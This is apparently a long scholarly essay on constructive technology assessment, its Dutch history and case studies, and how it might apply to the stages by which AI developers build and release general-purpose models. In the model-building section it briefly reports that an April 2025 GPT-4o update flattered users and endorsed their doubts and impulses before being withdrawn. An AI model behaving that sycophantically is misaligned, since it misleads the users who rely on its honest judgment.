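# Constructive technology assessment and the design of AI systems

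## Technology assessment, its late timing, and how an AI model is built

Technology assessment (TA) is the organised study of a technology's consequences for society, meant to inform decisions about it. Constructive technology assessment (CTA) is a variant that Dutch researchers and officials developed in the 1980s. Its practitioners try to change a technology during its design by involving users, critics and regulators. Whether that could work inside the companies that train large AI models depends a good deal on what the founders of CTA thought was wrong with ordinary TA, and on how such models are built.

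### Expert reports for parliaments

Technology assessment (TA) grew out of the forecasting studies of the 1950s, in which think tanks such as RAND predicted technical trends for corporations and government agencies. Meanwhile, the public was growing uneasy about side effects that appeared only long after a technology had spread. *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* (van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues, 1998) describes how American analysts responded with studies that tried to list all the effects of a technology in advance, especially the unintended and delayed ones. Cetron and Connor used the phrase "early warning system" in their 1972 definition of the new activity.

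The best-known home of this work was the Office of Technology Assessment, which the US Congress created in 1972. Legislators wanted their own experts because the existing ones worked for the president. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that year that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Its analysts gathered expert opinion and set out policy options. To stay neutral, they sometimes drew up different options for different sets of political values. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Opponents mainly charged that it duplicated the work of others, but they also complained that its reports were too slow for lawmaking.

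By then the method had a deeper problem. It assumed that analysts could predict both how a technology would develop and what effects it would have, and events in the 1970s undermined that assumption. Few forecasters expected the oil crisis of 1973, which made many existing assessments worthless, including some whose writers had hardly connected their subject with energy. Van den Ende and colleagues also cite a 1970 forecast that glass fibre would replace synthetic fibre in car tyres, which never happened, and the telephone, which companies introduced for business but customers came to use for conversation. TA practitioners came to promise less. Many stopped claiming to be objective and began to treat a study as material for discussion among the people concerned.

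### Promotion and control

Faster reports could have answered the complaint about slowness, but not the Dutch complaint that TA dealt with options engineers had already designed. Johan Schot, a historian of technology and one of the main writers on CTA, made this objection, and in *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development* (2001) he also applied it to newer kinds of TA that consult citizens. In both the older and newer kinds, the assessors aimed their findings at public policy and did not change the technology itself.

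Schot saw this as a symptom of how modern societies handle technology in general, which he summarized as "sponsor development and regulate application". His encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* describes two tracks. Designers in laboratories get plenty of room to tinker without thinking about effects, since such thoughts might cramp their creativity. Regulators deal with the harm afterwards by limiting how people may use the product, and they have no say in where the research goes. Different ministries often do the two jobs. Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, called this an "established division of labor between promotion and control", which can be shortened to the promotion and control split.

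Chimney filters and catalytic converters are Schot's standard example. Engineers design a furnace to produce heat or a car engine to produce motion, and others have to deal with the fumes later. Regulators then require a device at the end of the pipe. Schot wrote in 2001 that such devices had "barely made a dent" in pollution. He gave no figures, and the claim is too strong, since converters removed most of the carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from car exhaust. But a car with a converter burns as much petrol as before, and Schot's larger point was that environmental problems called for a drastic cut in the use of energy and materials, which no filter can provide. Somebody would have had to raise the matter while the engine, or the transport system around it, was still being designed.

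Schot concluded that the split also results in nobody taking responsibility for a product's effects. Developers hold that harm comes from the way people use the product, while users assume that the producer should never have been allowed to sell it and turn to the government for protection.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Assessing a technology earlier may not solve the timing problem, for a well-known reason that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, gave in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that the harms exist or are coming while it is still possible to change the technology, and that these two conditions seldom coincide. In the early stages, when control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling its development. By the time the consequences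 are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, trace the passage to page 19 of the book and find that writers on responsible innovation cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of the work.

Collingridge held that people know too little early on to justify intervention, not that they know nothing. An early critic may therefore be right and still have no case that would persuade a ministry or a board.

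Collingridge used the motor car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the car's design and the rules for its use, but nobody could foresee air pollution, leaded petrol or what cars would do to social life. Decades later everybody could see these things, but too much else had grown up around the car for anyone to change it easily. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this difficulty to interdependence, since changing one mature technology requires changing many others that have come to rely on it.

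Waiting therefore has a clear drawback, but so does acting early, because a government that restricts a new device on a guess may ban the wrong feature or lose a benefit that nobody had yet noticed. Collingridge proposed relying less on prediction and preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at small expense. He admitted that this flexibility is itself expensive, and Croy objects that nobody can tell how much of it to buy. An engineer in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. When time is short, as in a rush to be first in the market (one of Croy's examples), the less flexible path may be the reasonable one.

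Croy also thought the dilemma was drawn too sharply. Forecasters could say much more about the electric car in 1990 than anyone could say about the petrol car in 1908, since they had eighty years of experience with cars. Most technologies sit in between, with partial knowledge and partial room for change. This seems right, and CTA depends on it, because there would be little point in inviting more people to the design stage if nobody could know anything useful then.

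### The Dutch founding, 1975 to 1987

The Netherlands was slow to take up TA. In 1975 Terlouw, a member of parliament for the progressive liberals, proposed an institute on the American model, closely tied to parliament. The motion failed, mainly because most politicians did not yet consider the social effects of technology very important. *TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) describes what changed over the next ten years. The economy went into recession, and the government pushed innovation as a source of growth. At the same time, the public argued over nuclear energy, genetic engineering and microelectronics. In 1980 an advisory group on the social effects of microelectronics, chaired by Rathenau, recommended that the government carry out TA more regularly. In 1983 a committee on DNA research asked for a permanent body to watch for undesirable effects. Some people suspected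 that TA was a sales pitch for technology, others suspected that it was hostile to technology, and there was a general fear of more bureaucracy.

In a 1984 policy memorandum on the integration of science and technology in society, the government called for TA to become a continuous part of decision-making. It was to help people work out what they needed from a technology and feed that into strategic decisions as they arose. Until then, TA had usually been an expert analysis of impacts that used complex models and produced a report at the end.

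The government wanted to house the work in the Ministry of Education and Science. Members of parliament insisted on more distance, and the minister settled on a bureau under the Royal Academy of Arts and Sciences. The Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment (NOTA) opened there in 1986 with at most five staff. Under its founding decree, it was to study consequences as early as possible in order to embed technology in society. The shorter definition NOTA worked with left out embedding and covered only identifying, analysing and evaluating consequences for decision-makers. Its early practice fitted this shorter definition. NOTA began by managing a programme of studies by university researchers, with the American office as an important example and research reports as the usual product.

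CTA developed as one of several experiments inside this small bureau. Daey Ouwens, van Hoogstraten, Jelsma, Rip and Prakke wrote the preliminary study that set out the approach, which NOTA published in 1987 under a Dutch title that means roughly "Constructive technology assessment: an exploration". By Schot's account, their work had already influenced the drafting of the 1984 memorandum. The study recommended that every programme subsidising technology spend at least 1% of its funds on bringing TA studies into its decisions from the start. This modest sum would have put assessors on the promotion side of the split, paid from the same budget as the engineers. NOTA moved towards parliament and public debate after an evaluation in 1992.

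### How a general-purpose model is built

A general-purpose model is an AI model that its developer trains for no single use, and on which many companies then build products. The making of one runs through a series of stages, each with its own people in charge. (An AI developer, or lab, here means a company that trains such models.)

Building a model starts with collecting data. Staff gather text, computer code and images from the public web, buy licences from publishers, and use older models to write training material for the new one. They then discard much of this material. Developers now publish little about this step, so one of the more useful accounts is an older paper, Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's researchers removed duplicates, along with pages from sites that carried adult content or a lot of personal information, and trained on about 15 trillion tokens (a token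 is a word or part of one). Data researchers make most of these choices, and lawyers advise on copyright and privacy. Much of the work consists of setting thresholds for filters, which few people outside the team hear about.

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a computing cluster adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Meta used about 16,000 specialised chips for its largest Llama 3 model, and the biggest clusters have grown much larger since. Researchers test designs on small models beforehand. Senior research managers then decide the size of the model, the mixture of data and the length of the run, and top executives approve the spending. The pretrained model has a wide range of knowledge and skill but no consistent style, and it will continue almost any text in almost any voice.

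Post-training, the set of shorter stages that follows, shapes how the model behaves. Staff train it on examples of good answers, reward it for answers that human or automated graders prefer, and set it problems whose solutions a computer can check. Training on such problems has taken a much larger share of the computing since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024. Many developers also work from a behaviour specification, a written statement of how the model should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, puts the company's own rules before the instructions of businesses that build on the model, and those businesses' instructions before the user's. Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026 under the lead of the philosopher Amanda Askell, gives more space to reasons than to rules. Researchers turn these documents into training examples and grading instructions,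 but the finished model can still depart from them. The model's behaviour therefore depends both on the few people who write the specification and on the larger number who design the rewards.

Testing goes on throughout development and increases before release. Teams measure skill on standard tasks, try to provoke bad behaviour, and check whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. Some outside testers also get access. Who decides whether to release a model is clearer than who decides at other stages, because developers have written it down. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2024 version, left the decision to the chief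 executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. This arrangement is odd in terms of the Dutch diagnosis, because the same company handles both promotion and control, and the executives who answer for sales also rule on safety.

For the release, executives and product managers choose the price, the customers and the filters that will surround the model. Some developers publish the weights, which lets anyone download and alter the model and cannot be undone. Others keep the weights on their own servers and often change the model after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one such update. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Before launch, some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. But the standard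 tests looked fine and a trial with a small group of users had gone well, so OpenAI launched the update. It began to withdraw it three days after the rollout.

In the last stage, other companies build products on top of the model. A bank or a software firm writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to company records, and sometimes trains it further on the company's own examples. These firms decide what the model is for. They inherit the developer's earlier decisions, usually without knowing much about them, and adapt their software to how the model behaves. Ordinary users adapt too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, then fifteen months old, from ChatGPT. So many people protested that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days.

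## What constructive technology assessment is and what it is not

Subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back made OpenAI change course, but only after the company had removed the model. The founders of CTA wanted people in that position to have a say while engineers were still designing the technology. In 1997 Schot and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, described CTA as an attempt "to broaden the design of new technologies" through the "feedback of TA activities into the actual construction of technology". Guston and Sarewitz (2002) based their account of CTA in *Real-time technology assessment* on this description, though they doubted that CTA had a canonical one. They found that its practitioners mapped who had a stake in a technology and how it had been changing. Practitioners also ran early, controlled trials to reveal unexpected effects while people could still correct them,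 and got innovators and the public talking about what people wanted from the technology.

Broadening means adding actors and social considerations to a design process that technical experts would otherwise run. Schot complained in 2001 that firms usually perfect the technology, then check whether users accept it, and finally whether it complies with the rules. Feedback sometimes forces a redesign, but the order stays the same. In a broadened process, social questions would get as much attention as technical ones from the beginning and at each redesign.

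Schot chose the word "constructive" because everyone affected by a technology would share responsibility for constructing it. He did not mean politeness or the avoidance of conflict, though the word can suggest both. In a 2024 handbook chapter also titled *Constructive Technology Assessment*, Douglas Robinson gives a plainer reason: CTA practitioners want to take part in developing a technology.

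### Scripts

The argument for broadening starts from the observation that engineers cannot design a product without assuming something about its users, the rules that will apply, the infrastructure around it and who will be responsible for what. In a 1992 essay, the sociologist Madeleine Akrich called such a set of assumptions a script. One of her cases was a solar lighting kit that French engineers had designed for use in Africa. They had assumed a user who would leave the kit alone. To stop users from damaging it, they fixed the length of the wires and fitted connectors that ordinary shops did not sell. As a result, the kit suited only rooms of the right size, and a local electrician could not adapt it.

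Users have scripts too. When customers began to chat on the telephone, the companies considered it frivolous and, according to Schot, tried to discourage it before they saw a market in it.

In the encyclopedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment*, Schot described CTA as an early and regular confrontation between these different scripts. Designers rarely notice their own assumptions, so they can hardly list them for others to check. Someone with different assumptions has to be there. This is probably the best argument for CTA, because it does not depend on users knowing more than engineers or having better values.

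### Who takes part

Schot sorted the participants into "three or four categories". Technology actors invest in a technology and run its development. Societal actors, such as users, citizens and workers, live with the results. Regulating actors make rules and represent some kind of general interest. Often a go-between, whom Schot called a meta-actor, gets the others to interact and steers the exchange. One organisation can belong to several categories, as when a ministry subsidises, buys and regulates the same technology.

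Schot thought that CTA usually depends on the go-between. Few institutions have room for considering social effects during design, and people find it hard to appreciate perspectives and technical criticism from outside their field. The go-between might be a government agency, a consumer platform, or someone inside a company whose job is to work with users and social groups. Schot did not require the go-between to be independent of the developer, which leaves open what happens when one of the parties employs the person running the discussion.

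Creating interaction among these actors is the first and most important step, but they need not meet. Schot allowed that the interaction could be "quite diffuse", as when developers, buyers and regulators respond to each other's moves over several years. The definition therefore covers much more than meetings, which causes some trouble in the hard cases below.

### Anticipation, reflexivity and social learning

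Schot proposed three criteria for judging whether a CTA process is good. One is anticipation, which means regularly looking ahead for social effects. He expected users and citizens to raise such effects earlier than designers, who already have trouble foreseeing the market. Jelsma and Rip advised firms to run a separate track for social effects alongside product development. Schot did not think that anyone could predict all the effects, since technologies develop in unexpected ways, so he wanted people to go on anticipating after the product is in use and designers to keep it flexible enough to alter. His example of flexibility, taken from Herbold, was a waste disposal site designed so that later changes could reduce the risk. Because the design was not final, engineers and local groups had time to negotiate what a safe site would be. This approach is close to Collingridge's own advice and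 is also expensive. Schot admitted that some projects would go more slowly too, although he thought that most small design changes would need no negotiation.

In this literature, reflexivity is the ability to treat technical and social design as one process and to act accordingly. It does not mean introspection. A reflexive engineer who chooses a material for a car door knows that the choice also determines what a scrapyard can do with the door in fifteen years. People who become reflexive may argue more because they can see where their assumptions conflict. Schot did not consider this a failure and worried more about attempts to settle controversies. Jelsma and Wynne had found that people who try this often separate the technical facts from the assumptions about society and then restrict discussion of solutions that don't use the technology, which restores the split between promoting technology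 and controlling it.

Social learning means that developers, users and regulators learn from each other, and it has two orders. In first-order learning, people get better at stating existing wants and rules and at meeting them in the design, as when a car company finds out that drivers would like a quieter cabin. In second-order learning, they question the wants and rules themselves, as when the company and the drivers begin to ask whether a household needs its own car. Ordinary market research seldom gets that far because, as van den Ende and colleagues point out, people ask for a car rather than a "sustainable transportation service", though many of the same people would say they favour protecting the environment. Schot held that good CTA involves both orders.

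### Why broader is not automatically better

Schot changed his wording on broadening, and perhaps his view. In 2001 he wrote that CTA "embraces broadening as an end in itself". In the encyclopedia entry, a few years later, he wrote that broadening "is not an end in itself" and that "broader" need not mean "better". Broadening is better only where the process leaves room for anticipation, reflexivity and learning.

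The later version is easier to defend. If broadening were the goal, a company could succeed by doubling the number of people at a meeting, even if the newcomers arrived after the main decisions or came only to repeat a position their organisation had already fixed. Using the three criteria, an observer can call such a meeting a failure and see how to improve it.

Neither version includes a goal such as sustainability or privacy. Schot was explicit that developing wind energy, or a security system against bank fraud, does not automatically count as CTA, however worthwhile. Participants decide during the process what is desirable. The bank example shows why someone might want this, since a bank that watches payments more closely will catch more thieves but also learn more about its customers' lives. An assessor who began with either security or privacy as the goal would have decided which mattered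 more before hearing from any customers.

Schot still expected CTA to produce better technology with fewer unwanted effects. He thought developers would find it harder to ignore other people's wishes if their process were open to view, and that in a society used to CTA, ordinary people would learn to criticize designs competently and negotiate over them. In 2001 he called this an assumption, which is fair, since nothing in the definition guarantees it. For example, the participants might all be happy with a product that pollutes somebody else's river. Critics have emphasized this lack of fixed values.

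### Three strategies

Schot and Rip named three general strategies in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*: technology forcing, strategic niche management and "loci for alignment". Loci for alignment are places where a technology's promoters and critics can bring their plans into line, and only this strategy looks much like a dialogue.

In technology forcing, a government sets a requirement that no product on the market can meet, with a deadline. Such a rule affects products that engineers have not designed yet, unlike the regulation that the Dutch complained of, such as a rule that demands a chimney filter but leaves the furnace unchanged. Schot accepted technology forcing as CTA if the government designs it well enough to get developers, users and regulators responding to one another.

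In 1990 California required the largest carmakers to sell vehicles with no exhaust emissions. According to Access Magazine's *Who Will Buy Electric Cars?*, these vehicles had to make up 2% of seven companies' sales in the state at first, or about 20,000 vehicles, and 10% by 2003. The carmakers replied that electric cars cost too much to build and that customers would not choose them even at the same price as petrol cars. They also threatened to recover their losses by charging more for petrol cars. The state had no way to make people buy the electric cars it required companies to offer. In 1996 the regulators dropped the early quotas.

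PPIC (2007), a California think tank, concluded that the programme had in effect become a mandate for battery cars and had so far done little to make batteries cheaper or better. That conclusion was premature, since about a quarter of the new cars sold in California in 2023 were electric or plug-in hybrids, and Tesla had earned a lot of money in its early years by selling credits under the programme. Cheaper lithium batteries and federal subsidies also helped, so it is hard to say how much the mandate achieved. The programme is a weak example of CTA in any case, because the regulators set the goal beforehand, which fits poorly with Schot's rule that the participants work it out, and drivers could do little except buy the car or refuse it.

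Strategic niche management means temporarily protecting an immature technology from normal competition, so that people can use it in real conditions and its makers, users and regulators can learn from the results. The protection is then removed in stages. The idea arose because many environmental technologies work in demonstrations but never reach the market. Schot, Kemp and Maruo (1999) developed it for transport in *Strategic Niche Management as a Tool for Transition to a Sustainable Transportation*.

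Denmark had already done something similar with wind power. From 1979 the government paid 30% of the price of any wind turbine model approved by the national test station at Risø. Many of the buyers were farmers and local cooperatives. Their association published figures on how much electricity each make produced and how often it broke down, so manufacturers could not hide a bad design for long. After some turbines ran out of control in high winds, owners pressed for a second, independent brake, and the test station required one for approval. The government reduced the subsidy in steps and ended it in 1989, by which time Danish firms were major exporters. Building wind turbines is not in itself CTA, as Schot said, but the Danish programme comes close because the owners could affect the next design, although the government had decided in advance that it wanted wind power.

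Another case of alignment comes from the car industry, where the Dutch TA bureau, NOTA, studied recycling around 1990. As van den Ende and colleagues describe it, the study found two networks with conflicting aims. Designers wanted cars that were lighter, safer, better looking and less prone to rust, and they often used new materials to achieve this. Dismantling firms wanted to recover parts and materials and throw away as little as possible, and the new materials made this harder. Bringing the two groups into contact and adapting the design process contributed to a solution, though van den Ende and colleagues do not report how large the improvement was. The case illustrates alignment clearly because neither group had acted in bad faith, and the dismantlers had useful knowledge but no occasion to share it with designers.

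### Neighbouring approaches

Short definitions make CTA hard to distinguish from related methods. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA) defines CTA as encouraging "co-creation by integrating social concerns into technology design at an early stage". Without the word "co-creation", this definition would describe several other methods equally well.

Expert TA is the easiest to distinguish from CTA, because the technology's designers need not take part in it. Participatory TA looks much more like CTA because it includes lay people, but like expert TA it happens late and focuses on policy. Participatory TA and CTA are also judged by different standards. Schot cited the political scientist Frank Laird, who distinguished two views of democracy. On a pluralist view, participation works when more interest groups take part and learn from it. On a direct view, it works when more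 individual citizens take part, understand more, have equal access to resources and influence the final decision. Supporters of CTA might welcome all of this, but they judge CTA by whether the design process changes. Schot thought CTA would make design more democratic, but he did not make that its main purpose.

Guston and Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, an American approach related to CTA, for nanotechnology. Social scientists would work alongside laboratory researchers from the outset, use surveys and focus groups to follow changes in public knowledge and values, and compare the new field with historical cases. Guston and Sarewitz kept CTA's mapping and dialogue but dropped its experiments with the technology itself, because their method is meant for the stage at which scientists are still producing the knowledge. CTA also covers trials and products in use.

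Responsible innovation is harder to separate from CTA, and some practitioners regard it as a continuation of TA under a new name. *Developing a framework of responsible innovation*, by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, draws partly on a British research project in geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). Its framework has four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. The first two have the same names as Schot's criteria. One difference is that advocates of responsible innovation want to discuss the purpose of research from the start. *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, by Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, calls for reflection on the purposes of science and innovation as well as their products. This is a difference of emphasis, because second-order learning can lead CTA participants to the same questions. The clearer difference is over goals, at least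 in the version that the European Union adopted for its research funding. Brey (2016), in *Constructive Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation*, explains that projects under this version are supposed to serve social needs that EU policy has already defined, including sustainability. Schot left such needs for the participants to define.

Value sensitive design is a method for building chosen moral values into a product. Designers identify the relevant values, translate them into technical requirements and make trade-offs where the values conflict. Brey's example is a cash machine that blind people and speakers of other languages can use. He contrasts the method with ethical impact assessment, in which consulting stakeholders is central. The contrast is a little unfair to Batya Friedman, who developed the method with colleagues and expected designers to study the people a product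 would affect, including those who never use it. Even so, the designers remain in charge of the analysis, whereas in CTA the other parties argue for themselves and may change their own minds or the designers'.

Impact assessment starts with an existing project plan. Brey describes an ethical impact assessment as identifying and consulting stakeholders, analysing impacts and risks, and recommending ways to reduce them. It can change a design, sometimes substantially, and one done early with open-minded managers might be hard to tell from CTA. But it usually results in a safer version of the same plan, whereas CTA participants would help decide what to plan.

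Ordinary user testing happens during design and puts users in front of designers, so it meets two of the conditions that expert TA and participatory TA fail. But it gives users no chance to change the question.

### Hard cases

Schot illustrated that lack with car clinics, where manufacturers invite drivers to try the latest model and fill in a questionnaire. If the questionnaire covers comfort, speed and acceleration, the company will learn that drivers want more of each. Their answers may well influence the next model, but drivers cannot define the problem or suggest another way of getting about, and the engineers' script is never open to discussion. A car clinic therefore gives the company only first-order learning and is not CTA. A company could bring it closer to CTA by asking drivers to record their journeys and then discussing with them which ones went badly and why, although this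 would still leave out the people who breathe the exhaust fumes.

Residents of Groningen, a Dutch city with persistent traffic jams, had the freedom that car clinics deny their participants. In 1995 they organised four workshops, where they worked out how the city could remain accessible and came up with several traffic systems that Schot considered innovative and feasible. But the designers of the city's traffic system did not attend, so the residents could not learn why an engineer might reject a plan, and the engineers did not have to defend their assumptions. Schot judged that without interaction between lay participants and engineers, "the essential purpose of CTA is eliminated".

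This verdict seems right for the workshops, but it does not fit easily with Schot's remark that the parties need not share a room. If the city had required its engineers to answer each of the residents' plans in writing, and the residents had then revised the plans, the exchange should count under Schot's account of diffuse interaction. The Groningen workshops did not qualify because the designers gave no response, and their absence was only the most visible sign of this.

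A privacy feature that engineers design without outsiders is not CTA, even if their aim is good. Suppose engineers at a messaging company decide, out of real concern for their users, that every message should vanish after a month. Many users would be grateful, but a tenant in a dispute with a landlord, or a woman collecting evidence against a stalker, would lose messages they needed. The feature might still be the right choice on balance, but the engineers would have tested the design only against their own idea of a user. CTA refers to how people reach a design, not to how good the design is, so a CTA process could produce a worse product than good engineers working alone.

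The remaining case is a public panel whose report designers don't have to read. In 1993 the Rathenau Institute, as NOTA was then called, ran a respected panel on transgenic animals, which carry genes from another species. Fifteen lay people prepared themselves, questioned experts of their own choosing over three days and issued a closing statement. In the encyclopedia entry, Schot accepted that such consensus conferences can be CTA, but only when they "focus on influencing design and technical change". The 1993 panel was a public debate held to support parliament, so it falls under participatory TA. A similar panel that addressed its report to breeders and laboratories would be closer to CTA, and it would probably qualify if the breeders and laboratories had to reply.

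Designers can pass Schot's test without obeying the other participants, and he gave no measure of how much influence is enough. A company could send its engineers to every session, have them listen carefully and explain their assumptions, and then change nothing. This would meet some of the three criteria, since the engineers might have anticipated more and learned something. But CTA is supposed to feed back into the construction of a technology, and in this case it did not. It seems best to call this a failed CTA exercise, and to look for evidence of success in the design rather than in the meeting minutes.

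## How an exercise is run: the lab-on-a-chip trial

To find out whether a CTA meeting changed anything, an organiser has to go back to the participants once they have returned to work. Van Merkerk did this for his Utrecht University doctoral thesis, *Intervening in emerging nanotechnologies* (2007), with about fifty people who had taken part in a Dutch CTA trial on lab-on-a-chip technology between May 2005 and February 2006. A lab-on-a-chip is a small device in which tiny amounts of blood or another liquid flow through very fine channels, so that it can do an analysis that normally needs a laboratory.

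NanoNed, a Dutch nanotechnology research programme, funded the trial. It spent about 1% of its budget on how its results would fit into society, the share that the founders of CTA had recommended in 1987. NanoNed's analysts had to adapt the method because car designers and dismantlers can argue about an existing car, whereas nanotechnology in the early 2000s consisted mostly of laboratory results and promises. The analysts needed a way to learn what was happening in the field, and they had to give participants something definite to talk about.

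### Insertion

They learned through insertion, in which a CTA analyst moves about in a technical field, earns trust there and influences the field while studying it. The analyst visits laboratories, goes to conferences and sits in on meetings where researchers plan their next projects. Scientists are not obliged to allow this, so the analyst has to offer something in return, usually an overview of the field, which specialists tend to lack. An analyst whom the scientists find useful can also ask them awkward questions. But the analyst risks becoming only a support service, which is how nanotechnology researchers and officials tended to treat social scientists.

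Van Merkerk read the main journals back to the end of the 1980s and interviewed about twenty experts. He returned several times to one of them, Sabeth Verpoorte of the University of Groningen, to check his findings. When interviewees said that biotechnology companies might develop medical uses for the chips, he invited some of those companies to the trial.

Insertion can bring an analyst very close to a field. After the workshops, van Merkerk wrote an opinion article with one of the participants, Albert van den Berg, a professor of lab-on-a-chip technology at the University of Twente. While finishing his thesis, he worked part-time for Medimate, a Twente spin-off that was developing a chip-based test. He discloses both facts. Someone in this position knows what matters to the people in the field, but also has reasons to want the field to succeed. Insertion requires access, which analysts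 had in academic nanotechnology but mostly do not have at AI companies.

### Enactors and comparative selectors

CTA analysts expect people to judge a new technology differently depending on their relation to it. Enactors are committed to making the technology succeed, while comparative selectors weigh it against other options. *Anticipating Market Introduction of Nanotechnology-Enabled Drug Delivery Systems* (te Kulve 2014) takes this distinction from the management scholars Garud and Ahlstrom, who wrote of insiders and outsiders. Enactors tell stories of progress in which the rest of the world appears as obstacles, and they may mistake a simple question for opposition. Selectors, such as a health insurer deciding which drugs to pay for or a patient choosing between an injection and a pill, put costs and risks first.

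Te Kulve's field, drug delivery by tiny carriers that take a drug to the diseased part of the body, shows the trouble this can cause. Developers promised fewer side effects but had little clinical evidence. Market forecasters expected sales to grow from 1 billion dollars in 2010 to 136 billion in 2021. Large drug companies and investors grew wary of such broad claims, and nobody knew how regulators would assess the products. Te Kulve calls the result a waiting game, in which everyone holds back until somebody else moves.

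Arie Rip preferred the newer terms, enactor and selector, to insider and outsider because they describe roles that people can change. When a small firm with a new drug carrier approaches a drug company, the firm is the enactor and the drug company is the selector. A venture capitalist is a selector while comparing start-ups, but becomes an enactor after investing in one and wanting it to win. In practice, van Merkerk found that he could invite people by employer, since scientists and companies were nearly always enactors of lab-on-a-chip technology, and doctors, insurers and officials were nearly always selectors.

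Garud and Ahlstrom used the term "bridging event" for an occasion on which the two sides can "probe" each other's realities. A hearing at the US Food and Drug Administration is one example. A CTA workshop is a bridging event organised on purpose, before a product is ready for a hearing.

### Choices that are becoming hard to reverse

Before organising an exercise, the analyst tries to find out which choices in the field are already closing. Analysts in the NanoNed group looked for what they called emerging irreversibilities, the habits, standards and alliances that make some future choices easier and others harder. These develop between the time when a technology is wide open and the time when it is stuck, a period that the Collingridge dilemma can lead people to overlook.

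Van Merkerk built a database of about a thousand published statements on what people expected of lab-on-a-chip technology, what they planned to do and whom they worked with. One pattern he found was that biologists who experimented with living cells often chose chips made of polymer (plastic). Companies then began to manufacture polymer chips, and a consultancy sorted the companies in the field by the material they used. He reasoned that such a pattern strengthens as it is repeated and spreads from single laboratories to companies and beyond. But some biologists still used other materials, so he concluded that the choice had begun to settle but was not final.

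The real test of such a pattern is how much effort it takes to go against it, and van Merkerk admitted that he lacked the data to measure this. He found more broadly that many directions were still possible after more than fifteen years of research. Even the roles were unsettled. For instance, health insurers would have a large say in which tests doctors could afford to use, yet others in the field hardly mentioned them.

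### Scenarios, and workshops without consensus

A sociotechnical scenario is a story of how a technology and its social setting could develop together, and analysts use it to prepare a discussion. Te Kulve explains that nanotechnology needed such stories because many of its products were still imaginary, so any account of their effects had to be imagined too. A good scenario starts from what people in the field are already doing and then follows the responses that each move might provoke.

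Analysts at the University of Twente wrote one set of scenarios about nanotechnology in food packaging, where producers and retailers were holding back because they did not know how consumers and regulators would react. In the first story, university and industry researchers work together but produce only niche products. In the second, stricter rules drive small companies away, while large ones welcome the certainty and proceed cautiously. In the third, a new consortium persuades consumer organisations and risk researchers to join by offering them some influence over the technology. The waiting fully ends only in this story. An enactor who reads all three might notice that regulation, which looked like an obstacle, could also prompt companies to act.

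The analysts did not mean these stories as forecasts, and one that does not come true can still be useful. Participants have to find it believable, because they will ignore a story that gets their own business wrong. It should also contain something they had not thought of.

Participants in the workshop that follows do not have to agree, although some other Dutch work, notably interactive technology assessment, did aim at consensus or a joint solution. They spend a few hours trying out each other's points of view and then make their own decisions. Agreement is not required because people speak more freely when nothing they say commits their employer, and an insurer and a chip maker can learn what each other will do without sharing an opinion. The drawback is that nobody leaves with an obligation, which matters a good deal for what happened after the Dutch trial.

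### Social scientists inside laboratories

A related practice, midstream modulation, places a social scientist in the laboratory instead of taking researchers out of it for workshops. "Midstream" refers to the stage after a funder has approved the research and before there is a product for regulators or buyers to judge. "Modulation" refers to small adjustments in work already under way.

The best-known example is the Socio-Technical Integration Research project, which Erik Fisher of Arizona State University led with funding from the US National Science Foundation. It placed doctoral students in about twenty laboratories in several countries, typically for some weeks at a time. The students regularly asked researchers what decision was coming up, what considerations affected it, what the alternatives were and what each might lead to. These questions can influence the research. For example,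 a chemist who has to name the alternatives to a toxic catalyst every week may end up trying one.

This method reaches everyday technical decisions that no workshop would discuss. But users and critics are absent, so outside concerns have to come from the student or from the researcher's own reflection, and the method does little of the broadening that CTA calls for.

### Preparing the participants

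Van Merkerk divided his trial into three steps, and the participants did not meet until the third. He first narrowed the subject to medical diagnosis, because Dutch researchers and companies were strong in health care and he feared that some people would have nothing to say about a wider subject. He then invited scientists, companies, doctors and other health professionals, officials, investors and insurers. He asked them to commit to the whole project, which would take about one day of their time. The project lasted about nine months, which is longer than AI developers now usually take between model releases.

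The first step was to send everybody two three-page texts. One covered the history of the field and the people and organisations that had entered it, and the other described the scientific advances. Otherwise, a policy official would have arrived knowing far less than a chip researcher, who in turn might have known little about the field outside the laboratory.

In the second step, each participant constructed a personal scenario during an interview of one to two hours, whereas in the Twente approach analysts write the stories. The interviewer laid out a sheet with four boxes, for technological, economic, political and socio-cultural matters, and chose a first question to suit the person. The interviewer might ask a scientist which chip-based medical tests would be on the market in 2010, or an official what changes policymakers would make to Dutch health care in the next five years. Once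 the person felt at ease, the interviewer moved on to the neighbouring boxes, marked each item as a fact, a barrier or a stimulus, and drew arrows between the items.

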